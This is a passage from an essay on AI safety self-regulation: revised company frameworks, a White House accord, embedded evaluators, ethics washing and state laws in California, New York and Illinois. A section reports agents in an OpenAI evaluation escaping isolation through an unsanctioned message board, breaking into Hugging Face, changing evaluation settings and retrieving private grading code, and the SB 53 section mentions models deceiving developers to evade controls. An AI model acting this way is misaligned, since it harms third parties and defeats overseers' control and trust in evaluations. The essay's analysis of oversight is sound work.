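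Google DeepMind published a new version of its framework on the day Google removed the weapons pledge. Google DeepMind said that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer adopts them, and that Google's own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. In September 2025, however, Google tightened its rules by adding harmful manipulation to the dangers it tests for and extending its safety reviews to some large internal uses of its models.

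Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had contained the clearest promise. According to PC Gamer, it originally committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures those models required. Anthropic had already narrowed one of those procedures in May 2025, when it amended the policy so that its stricter security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It first applied that standard to a model eight days later.

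Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. The new version separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans, and provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would still delay development if the company itself judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

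Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation (repeated in Firstpost). The company issued version 3.1 less than six weeks later.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. Defenders of the revised policy can reply that a company should be free to admit that a policy isn't working, and that companies will promise less if people treat every revision as a betrayal. That is a fair point about revisions in general. But Anthropic could have said in 2023 that it would pause only if its competitors did, and people who trusted the original policy had no reason to assume that condition.

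A serious argument against pausing alone is that a less careful developer may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But if every developer's safeguards depend on what the others do, the least careful can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than such a competitor would slow the decline but not set a minimum. The usual solution is a rule that binds all competitors, and Anthropic cited the lack of one.

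### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI also reported that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

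OpenAI had written about this kind of danger before the attack. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explained how the company's practices matched new legal requirements. The framework covers models in public use and, in some cases, models used inside the company that might get around human oversight. It is less clear whether a model being evaluated counts as in use. Under the older Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" capabilities needs adequate safeguards before release, but these agents did their damage during a test.

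Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored employees' worries about its models' cybersecurity months before the attack. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives asked for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. Those checks might not have prevented the break-in, but the account closely matches what ethics staff at other companies told interviewers.

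OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Nobody could penalise the company simply for breaking its own framework, but people could sue over the consequences. Duball reports that a legal advocacy group and a law firm filed a class action in San Francisco under California's computer fraud law, arguing that OpenAI could not use its agents' autonomy as an excuse.

### The industry's plan for a standards body

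Hassabis proposed a different kind of enforcement that same month: a US organisation, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The three began talking before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

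Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine them or expel them from the business. It can do this because federal law generally requires brokers that deal with the public to join, and because the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it. A body that AI companies could leave at will would be more like Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, than like FINRA.

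Industry funding would help the new body hire experts and pay for large tests, but it would also give the largest developers influence over the rules. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. As a rival, he has an obvious interest in making this accusation, but a rule requiring very expensive tests could keep smaller companies out of the market. Senator Bernie Sanders opposed voluntary standards altogether and called for binding international rules.

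### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed a two-page accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment.

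Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording. Each company promised four layers of controls and audits:

- **Controls:** The company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and poor alignment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
- **Internal checks:** A team with the authority to do so makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
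- **External checks:** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- **Board oversight:** An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This procedure is better than the one in the 2023 White House pledges because it assigns the work to particular people and includes outsiders. It might also have helped with the warnings at OpenAI, since an auditor who heard them could have taken them to the board committee. But the company decides what "intended" means, so an auditor could approve weak controls that worked as designed. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has much the same limit. The auditors also report to the company's board, not to the public.

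The accord creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

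Five days later, Trump announced a task force on AI. Its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the director of national intelligence (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The task force soon told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so it might penalize a company that falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but probably not one that admitted it had not.

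### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

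OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) says that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Auditors at AstraZeneca had to rely on the business to tell them which systems existed. Evaluators who spend months inside a company, reading its internal messages and talking to engineers, have a better chance of finding a problem that no one planned to show them. The public can also learn from what the evaluators publish, even if parts are redacted.

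The comparison with bank examiners is imperfect because Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. A bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to change. An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation has some reason to soften a criticism, even if the company never asks it to. A redaction that protects a trade secret may also hide the evidence a reader needs. The arrangements are too new to show how often any of this happens.

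The evaluators also need reliable tests. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Better access will not solve that problem, though it may help evaluators notice when a test has stopped working.

### California's suit and December's promises

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet tested the claim. If the case goes ahead, the employees' earlier warnings could become important evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. A lawsuit can therefore give legal weight to internal records that the company was free to ignore when its staff wrote them, but it can also lead other companies to keep fewer records.

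In early December the White House and the six signatories of the accord agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a meeting of its board committee, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

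In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, which seems more accurate. The dates at least make the promises easier to check, since by February anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is.

The Dumfries House Principles, which several developers signed in Britain the same week, are harder to check. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held with the industry in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that organises conferences, drafted them. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. The ten principles call for AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design", for human control, and for fairness and human dignity. LaCasse notes that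 it is unclear whether they bind anyone.

The negotiations took about two months and involved what the King called "robust debate", so the companies evidently thought the wording mattered. But the words are much the same as those Jobin and her colleagues counted in 2019.

### The charge of ethics washing

Critics call promises of this kind ethics washing, which means using ethical language or ethics bodies to look responsible, or to avoid regulation, without changing conduct. Ben Wagner argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that companies offered ethics as an easy substitute for law. Wagner also worried about "ethics shopping", in which a company picks whichever principles suit it.

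Wagner proposed several conditions for taking a company's ethical commitments seriously. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and someone independent should oversee the work. The company should explain its decisions and justify its choice of values. It should not treat ethics as a replacement for human rights, and it should say how its commitments relate to the law.

Google's council would have involved outsiders but given them no oversight role. The September accord provides for auditors but lets the companies choose them, and says little about how outsiders would take part. The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI come closest to the independent oversight Wagner wanted, although the companies can end the arrangement.

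The Google cases support Bietti's warning that companies' misuse of ethics is no reason to dismiss it. Google paid Gebru and Mitchell to work on ethics, and they did it well enough to embarrass the company. If Google had wanted only an appearance of ethics, hiring less independent people would have been safer.

Paul de Laat tested the charge of ethics washing in *Companies Committed to Responsible AI* (2021) by looking for what 24 companies had done to put their principles into practice. Three of the largest had taken valuable steps, mostly by developing software tools and giving them away, and de Laat concluded that they were not merely ethics washing. About ten companies had also said publicly that AI needed government regulation, which does not fit the idea that they all wanted to escape it. But de Laat relied on what companies had published, and a company can release a good tool for measuring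 bias without using it on its most profitable product.

Floridi, who has also warned about ethics washing, allows that self-regulation can prepare companies for later laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, adapts parts of a voluntary policy to meet legal duties. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to publish frameworks like those several had already written voluntarily.

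In most of these cases, the companies seem to have meant at least part of what they promised, then changed the promise when it became too costly. Google gave up some military work after making its pledge, and Anthropic put stricter security in place under its policy. On this evidence, ethics washing is too simple an explanation for most of the changes. But outsiders can't observe a company's motives, and people relying on a promise are little better off if the company was sincere until a competitor caught up.

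The charge is stronger when it concerns avoiding regulation. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Not all the companies shared that opposition, but an accord with no penalties still lets a government say it has acted.

Two Washington think tanks published different views of self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler of the Brookings Institution argued that AI laboratories must make decisions in the public interest, and that self-regulation is not enough to achieve this.

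The accord improves on earlier pledges, as Londono suggests, but the case histories better support Wheeler's conclusion. Google and Anthropic removed promises that had become burdensome, and neither needed outside consent.

### Laws that require a company to plan

A legislature that wants to bind AI developers may not know what to require of them. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described one solution in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Management-based regulation requires companies to study their own risks, write a plan for controlling them and follow it, whereas most regulation requires them to use a particular technology or achieve a particular result.

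A law of the usual kind might prohibit the imagined lender from considering an applicant's college, or set a maximum gap in approval rates. A management-based law would require the lender to look for unfair differences, decide how to reduce them and keep records that an inspector could read. Food safety law already works this way in many countries. A fish processor has to identify the points where its products could become contaminated, set limits for each and monitor them.

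Coglianese and Lazer argued that this approach suits industries in which companies differ greatly and regulators cannot easily measure the result. Both are true of AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails* (2025), Coglianese and Colton Crum recommend the approach for AI because the technology has so many uses and changes so fast that fixed rules would soon no longer suit it.

Requiring companies to plan for reducing harm can work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied about 31,000 American factories. Those in states that required plans for reducing toxic chemicals cut their releases by roughly 30% more than the others did. The effect disappeared after about six years, perhaps because the factories had made all the cheap improvements by then or because planning had become routine. The states did not generally require factories to carry out their plans, so having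 to look for improvements seems to have been useful in itself.

A company that doesn't want to change can still write a plan that requires little of it. The regulator then needs enough expertise to recognise a bad plan and the power to reject it.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have applied this approach to frontier AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, how they secure their models and who is responsible. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who raise serious concerns, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

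SB 53 makes a developer's voluntary framework enforceable, but the developer still decides what to promise in it. The developer can weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in effect when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and it did not prohibit such a change.

Developers also have a reason to keep their more ambitious promises out of the document that the state can enforce. The state may find it harder to penalise a company for failing to follow a practice that appears only in its voluntary policy. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law, and its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* applies only the relevant parts. Anthropic also wrote a separate document for California.

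SB 53's definition of an incident leaves another gap. It covers loss of control over a model if this causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody and began in an evaluation, although not one that OpenAI had designed to make its agents attack another company. Lawyers could argue either way on whether OpenAI had to report it.

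New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, so it may matter less than the publicity or lawsuits that could follow.

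The bill that New York's legislature first passed was stricter: it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's, without that prohibition. As Google did with its weapons pledge, the state replaced a limit on conduct with procedural duties, although New York's duties have legal force. The act also creates an office to oversee developers within the Department of Financial Services, which investigated the Apple Card.

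Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, resembles the other two laws but is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. A developer that has already hired an auditor under the White House accord may be able to adapt that arrangement, but the audits will no longer be optional in Illinois.

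If developers choose and pay these auditors, the auditors may face the same pressures as the factory auditors in Gujarat. Illinois could reduce that risk by rechecking a sample of the audits itself. It would need staff who understand frontier models well enough to notice what an auditor has missed.
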